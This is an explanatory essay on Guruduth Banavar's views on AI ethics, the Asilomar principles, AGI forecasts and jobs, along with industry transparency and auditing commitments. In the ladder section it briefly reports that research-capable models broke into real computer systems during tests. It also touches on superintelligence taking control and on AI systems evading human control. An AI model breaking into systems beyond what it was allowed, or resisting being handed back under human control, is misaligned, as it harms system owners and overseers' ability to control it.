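By then, more than half of the Partnership on AI's members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. But the Partnership took no position on banning facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold while the ACLU and other members campaigned for bans. That same year, it bluntly opposed an algorithm that the federal prison service had used to help choose prisoners for early release.

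Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect, and that changing an industry takes time. She said membership had already led companies to make some changes, and she mentioned their participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She would not name the companies that had taken part in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, so nobody outside could check that part of her answer.

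The Partnership has since grown to more than 150 partners as of July 2026. Companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). IBM is still a partner, and Rossi received one of the Partnership's awards in 2025. The Partnership has moved closer to lawmaking than its founders suggested it would, and helped to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. This work gives members a way to influence the rules, though it isn't necessarily lobbying.

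Rebecca Finlay, the present chief executive of Partnership on AI, comes close to conceding the critics' point. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," she said when Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public record of what organisations are doing about responsible AI. "What it lacks is proof." The organisations will document their own actions, and an annual report will assess the results. The public will get access to the record in spring 2027, more than ten years after the partnership's launch.

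### How much do the companies disclose?

Two recent assessments give an idea of what voluntary openness has achieved. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews more than 150 documents to see what 13 developers of large general-purpose models, including IBM, publish about the effects of those models. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. The leading developers had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the others only limited progress. Nobody outside the companies knows how often harms and serious incidents occur.

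*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from their training data to the effects of their products. IBM scored 95, the highest result since the index began in 2023. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the drop, but most of the previously scored companies also did worse. Meta (formerly Facebook) lost half its points. It was in a middle group of seven companies, including Amazon and Google, that averaged 36.

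IBM's score is good evidence that it kept the promise of transparency, at least for its main AI model. The index measures disclosure, so the score doesn't show that the model is safe or fair. The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits Banavar's argument that trust leads to adoption, since a bank can demand answers before it signs a contract, while someone who downloads a free chatbot usually can't. For many of the topics where companies disclose least, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring improvement, and they suggest considering government intervention.

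### The auditors of December 2026

The newest commitments include outside checks with a deadline, which Banavar's plan lacked. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 for their internal controls, which should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By the same date, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

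These are the six companies that signed the administration's AI accord in September. Of the Partnership's five founders, only Google and Meta signed.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. Each company will also hire its own auditor, and the minimum standards are internal. If the company also decides what the auditor will measure, it can still pick measures that make it look good, a risk that Banavar's former colleagues raised in *FactSheets*.

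## What did he expect of human-level AI and of jobs, and what did he endorse at Asilomar?

Ten days before Ginni Rometty presented IBM's three principles at Davos, Banavar was at a conference in California where AI researchers were drawing up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. These overlap with IBM's on privacy and human control, but they also cover subjects IBM left out, such as catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

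### How the principles were chosen

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference. Its staff first collected proposals from existing reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into a draft, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They surveyed the participants beforehand and revised the draft. At the conference, small groups debated each principle and sometimes produced several competing versions. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

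This procedure favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains no penalties and almost no numbers, and more than 5,700 people have signed it.

On the morning of 7 January, Banavar sat on an eight-person panel on creating human-level AI, whose other members included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the session's questions were whether human-level AI would happen, when and how, what obstacles remained, and how to stop future systems from malfunctioning or being hacked. The afternoon was about superintelligence.

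### His comments, principle by principle

Banavar explained his signature in an interview with the institute, *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (Conn, 2017). He thought some of the principles followed naturally from human rights, while others needed public discussion or "deep research". In 2015, when Selyukh asked him whether AI should have a code of ethics, he had said only that technologists should think about ethics every day. He expected laws to come later, after activists demanded them, as had happened with medical privacy. By signing the principles, he accepted that researchers should make some commitments before such laws existed.

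He cared most about principle 9, which makes designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse. He said the community needed to take it more seriously. He had earlier held that a doctor is responsible for a misdiagnosis made with Watson's help. The doctor may still answer for the treatment, but under principle 9 the people who built the software share moral responsibility for it.

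Banavar went further than principle 12, on privacy, which gives people the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. He was also concerned with what a system infers from that data. He said AI can build up a "persona" of someone, including their personality and emotional make-up, and that he wanted to control how it did so. The difference matters because an employer could lawfully hold a worker's emails and still infer from them that the worker is anxious or thinking of leaving. IBM sold a roughly similar tool. Banavar told Cooper, in *Turing Lecture 2017*, that Watson could identify a writer's personality type from a passage. He did not explain how the writer would exercise the right he had described.

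Banavar wanted to rewrite only principle 15, under which the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". He agreed with the aim but thought it should apply to every technology, and he proposed that prosperity should be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population".

Suppose AI adds $10 million a year to the income of a town with 1,000 workers, and employers offer everyone a free course in the new skills. A hundred people finish the course and receive the whole gain. This satisfies Banavar's version, because everyone had the opportunity, but not the original, because the other 900 got nothing. The original requires whoever holds the gains to share them, perhaps through wages or taxes, while Banavar's version only requires them to keep the opportunity open and leaves workers to take it. Some of the 900 may have been ill, or too close to retirement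 for the course to be worthwhile.

He may not have intended all of this. In the same answer he said that "everyone should benefit" and find their lives changed for the better, which is a standard for results that is at least as demanding as the original. But he chose the same word again a month later, when he restated IBM's principle of "skills" as "opportunity".

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Banavar defined intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources and use it to predict the future and adapt to it, and he saw no reason why machines could not do that. He also said he didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which sounds more ambitious than cautious.

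Other signatories understood the same sentence differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, took it as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, because he worried more about lost jobs and terrorists. So the 90% support for this principle is weak evidence that the participants agreed about the danger.

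Banavar said he "strongly" believed principle 20, that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life and should be planned for accordingly. His reason was that people control the world because of their intelligence. He concluded that people working with AI would solve problems in health, education and the environment, and he called this more realistic than autonomous AI, "which is too far out". Those who fear superintelligence often start from the same premise but conclude that more intelligent machines could take control from people.

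### No ceiling, but a long way to go

Banavar signed principle 19, a commitment not to assume a ceiling on AI, four months after writing in his white paper that the science of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was in a "supremely early phase". The two positions are consistent, because he could expect slow progress without assuming a limit on how far AI could eventually go.

His position is harder to square with principle 20. In the white paper he also expected much progress from specialised AI "before AGI can even be contemplated", and it is difficult to plan for something nobody can yet contemplate. In *The Future of AI*, Tegmark (2016) reported that Murray Shanahan of Imperial College described two common mistakes about human-level AI at a New York University symposium in January 2016. One is to think it is only a couple of years away, and the other is to think it is so distant that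 we needn't think about it much. Banavar avoided the first and came close to the second. He told Conn that he thought about the long-term issue "off and on". But *Cognitive Computing* (Banavar, 2015), the abstract for his talk in a 2015 American Physical Society session on whether AI was an existential risk or a boon, described what Watson could do and did not mention risk.

Banavar's definition made AGI seem more remote because it included self-awareness and consciousness. In his Dublin lecture, according to Silicon Republic, he placed a humanoid robot, the "Turing Android", at the last stage of AI's development, further away than most people realise. At the New York symposium, Hassabis had defined human-level AI by what it can do, as a system or set of systems that does everything people do, only better. A machine might meet much of that definition without a body or consciousness. Companies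 went on to build machines of this kind, which Banavar's account hardly allowed for.

Many experts were unsure at the time. At the symposium, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought human-level AI might be quite far off, while Bart Selman of Cornell said a good number of researchers could see systems covering perhaps 90% of human intelligence within a few decades. Two years later, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 leading figures in AI to guess when AGI would arrive. Five declined, and the other 18 guesses ranged from 2029 to 2200, according to an excerpt published by Packt.

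Two dismissive statements by IBM colleagues are easy to mistake for Banavar's. In *IBM Researcher* (Eadicicco, 2016), Murray Campbell, one of the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue, called fears about AI "overblown" and said serious safety problems were decades away. David Kenny, the senior vice president for Watson, wrote to Congress in June 2017 that he disagreed with "dystopian views" of mass job losses and an AI "overlord". Banavar had left IBM by then. Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* attacked Kenny's letter and quoted a reply from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spoken at Asilomar. Tallinn said that critical decisions would stay with people only if somebody did the hard work of making autonomous AI stop and hand control back. The same point could fairly be put to Banavar, who assumed that people would go on setting the goals.

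### A decathlon for machines

Banavar did propose ways to measure progress. With Campbell and another IBM researcher, Sam Adams, he designed a replacement for the Turing test, described in *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016). They objected that the Turing test rewards deception, looks only at language and depends on judges' opinions. It also gives no clear measure of partial success, because a program that fails to fool the judges gets the same result even if it is much better than last year's.

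The I-athlon would work like the Olympic decathlon, in which an athlete can win on total score even if specialists would beat them in every event. The paper lists 21 candidate events, including planning, translation, video understanding, common-sense physics and imagination. Each event has five levels. Test results from large numbers of volunteers would set the first four, which cover the range of human proficiency. The fifth is for performance well above that range.

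In a planning event, for example, software would generate a puzzle with blocks of various shapes, perhaps with wind or an earthquake, and ask the contestant to build to a certain height, with extra points for using fewer blocks. The software could produce endless new puzzles, so nobody could memorise the answers, and could reproduce an old one exactly for a rival to attempt. In another event, the contestant would put a video's shuffled frames back in order. The score would be the share placed correctly, so this event, like the planning one, would need no judge.

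Adams and colleagues saw that a team could cheat by combining many narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one for each event. They therefore wanted each event to require several abilities at once. This would make the switch harder to build, though a large enough collection of narrow programs might still do well.

The paper's stated aim was to speed up coordinated progress towards "human-level AI and beyond". This is surprising because Banavar wrote in the white paper the same year that there was "little commercial or societal imperative" for creating machines that replicate human thought. The I-athlon rewards rational behaviour over humanlike behaviour, which fits his dislike of imitation but fits less well with his claim that matching people was not the goal.

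Banavar used a simpler scale in an undated set of slides, *The Future of Work in the Cognitive Computing Era*. It is a ladder from elementary school to professional life. On the lower rungs, a machine does homework, tells stories and passes fourth-grade tests. Further up, it takes the SAT, writes term papers and tutors high-school students, and near the top it passes the bar exam, writes a dissertation and designs experiments. The ladder also includes achievements that no exam measures well, such as acting ethically, managing people, formulating goals and understanding "undocumented practices".

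### How far up the ladder is AI now?

AI has reached most of the academic milestones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated bar exam and scored highly on parts of the SAT and GRE. By late 2026, AI had gone beyond dissertation-level work. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, which shared a sign error.

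Several of Banavar's expectations have proved wrong. He thought a machine would need a full, stage-by-stage education to reach general ability. Developers instead trained models on huge amounts of text from every educational level at once, and the same model can now write a school essay and a research proof. He expected specialised systems to bring benefits long before general ones were worth thinking about, but general-purpose models now do much of the work for which IBM sold separate Watson products. Autonomous AI is no longer "too far out", since agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

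The other side of the ladder is less complete. Models that write research papers have also broken into real computer systems during tests, so they have reached "write dissertations" without reaching "act ethically". No child would climb in that order. The ladder is a flawed measure for machines because it borrows from schools, where reaching a high rung suggests that a child has mastered the lower ones. Researchers have to test a machine on each rung separately, as the I-athlon's events would have allowed.

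Banavar's caution about robots has held up better. Nobody has yet built the Turing Android or a robot football team that can beat the best human players. Richards gives the lecture's target date for the football team as 2030, while Silicon Republic gives it as 2050. Nobody has shown that a machine is conscious, so by his definition AGI has not arrived. But that definition is a poor guide to how AI can affect the economy, because an employer deciding whether to hire a junior programmer doesn't need to know whether the software is self-aware.

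### Jobs and the bank tellers

Banavar expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. In the white paper he wrote that "study after study" had found net job growth from technological advances like AI, and he quoted the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on technology's long record of raising overall employment. The quotation begins with "Historically", so it supports a claim about earlier technologies but doesn't establish that AI will have the same effect.

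"Old industries and jobs disappear. New ones are created," Banavar argued in *The Future of Knowledge Work* (Hamm, 2015), a post based on a talk for Nobel Week. He thought this round of change would affect knowledge work itself. In the Turing Lecture, he expected many more menial jobs to disappear and many people to need new skills.

His favourite example was the bank teller. On one slide he cited the economist James Bessen and noted that the number of tellers had kept growing despite cash machines, and that tellers now spent their time on customer relationships and investments. He also gave the example of licensed practical nurses. People had thought them obsolete three decades earlier, but their numbers then rose by 37% and their hourly wages by 24%.

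The explanation is elastic demand, meaning that people buy a lot more of something when it gets cheaper. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen reported that the average city bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of city branches rose by 43%. For every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers, there were later 143 branches with about 1,860. The new branches made up for most of the lost jobs in cities, and nationally the number of tellers kept rising for some years.

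The number of tellers then fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to fewer than 400,000 in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cash machines had taken over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still had a reason to visit the branch. Online and mobile banking removed much of that reason, and banks closed branches. The decline had already begun when Banavar showed his slide. His example is good evidence both that automating part of a job can leave employment intact for decades and that a later technology can then reduce it.

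The current evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book *The Second Machine Age* Banavar had cited in the white paper, returned to the subject with Chandar and Chen in August 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was partly responsible.

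None of these studies refutes Banavar's forecast of net growth, which had no date and concerned the whole economy. They are harder to reconcile with his belief that smart machines "make the rest of us more like the best". If that were the main effect, beginners should gain the most, because they have the least expertise of their own. But an employer can also give the assistant to an experienced worker and hire nobody. Campbell had acknowledged this in 2016, when he told Eadicicco that with cognitive assistants "we don't need as many people to do that particular job", though he too expected new opportunities to follow. How much those opportunities help the young people in Brynjolfsson's figures depends on how soon they come and whether they are open to someone without experience.
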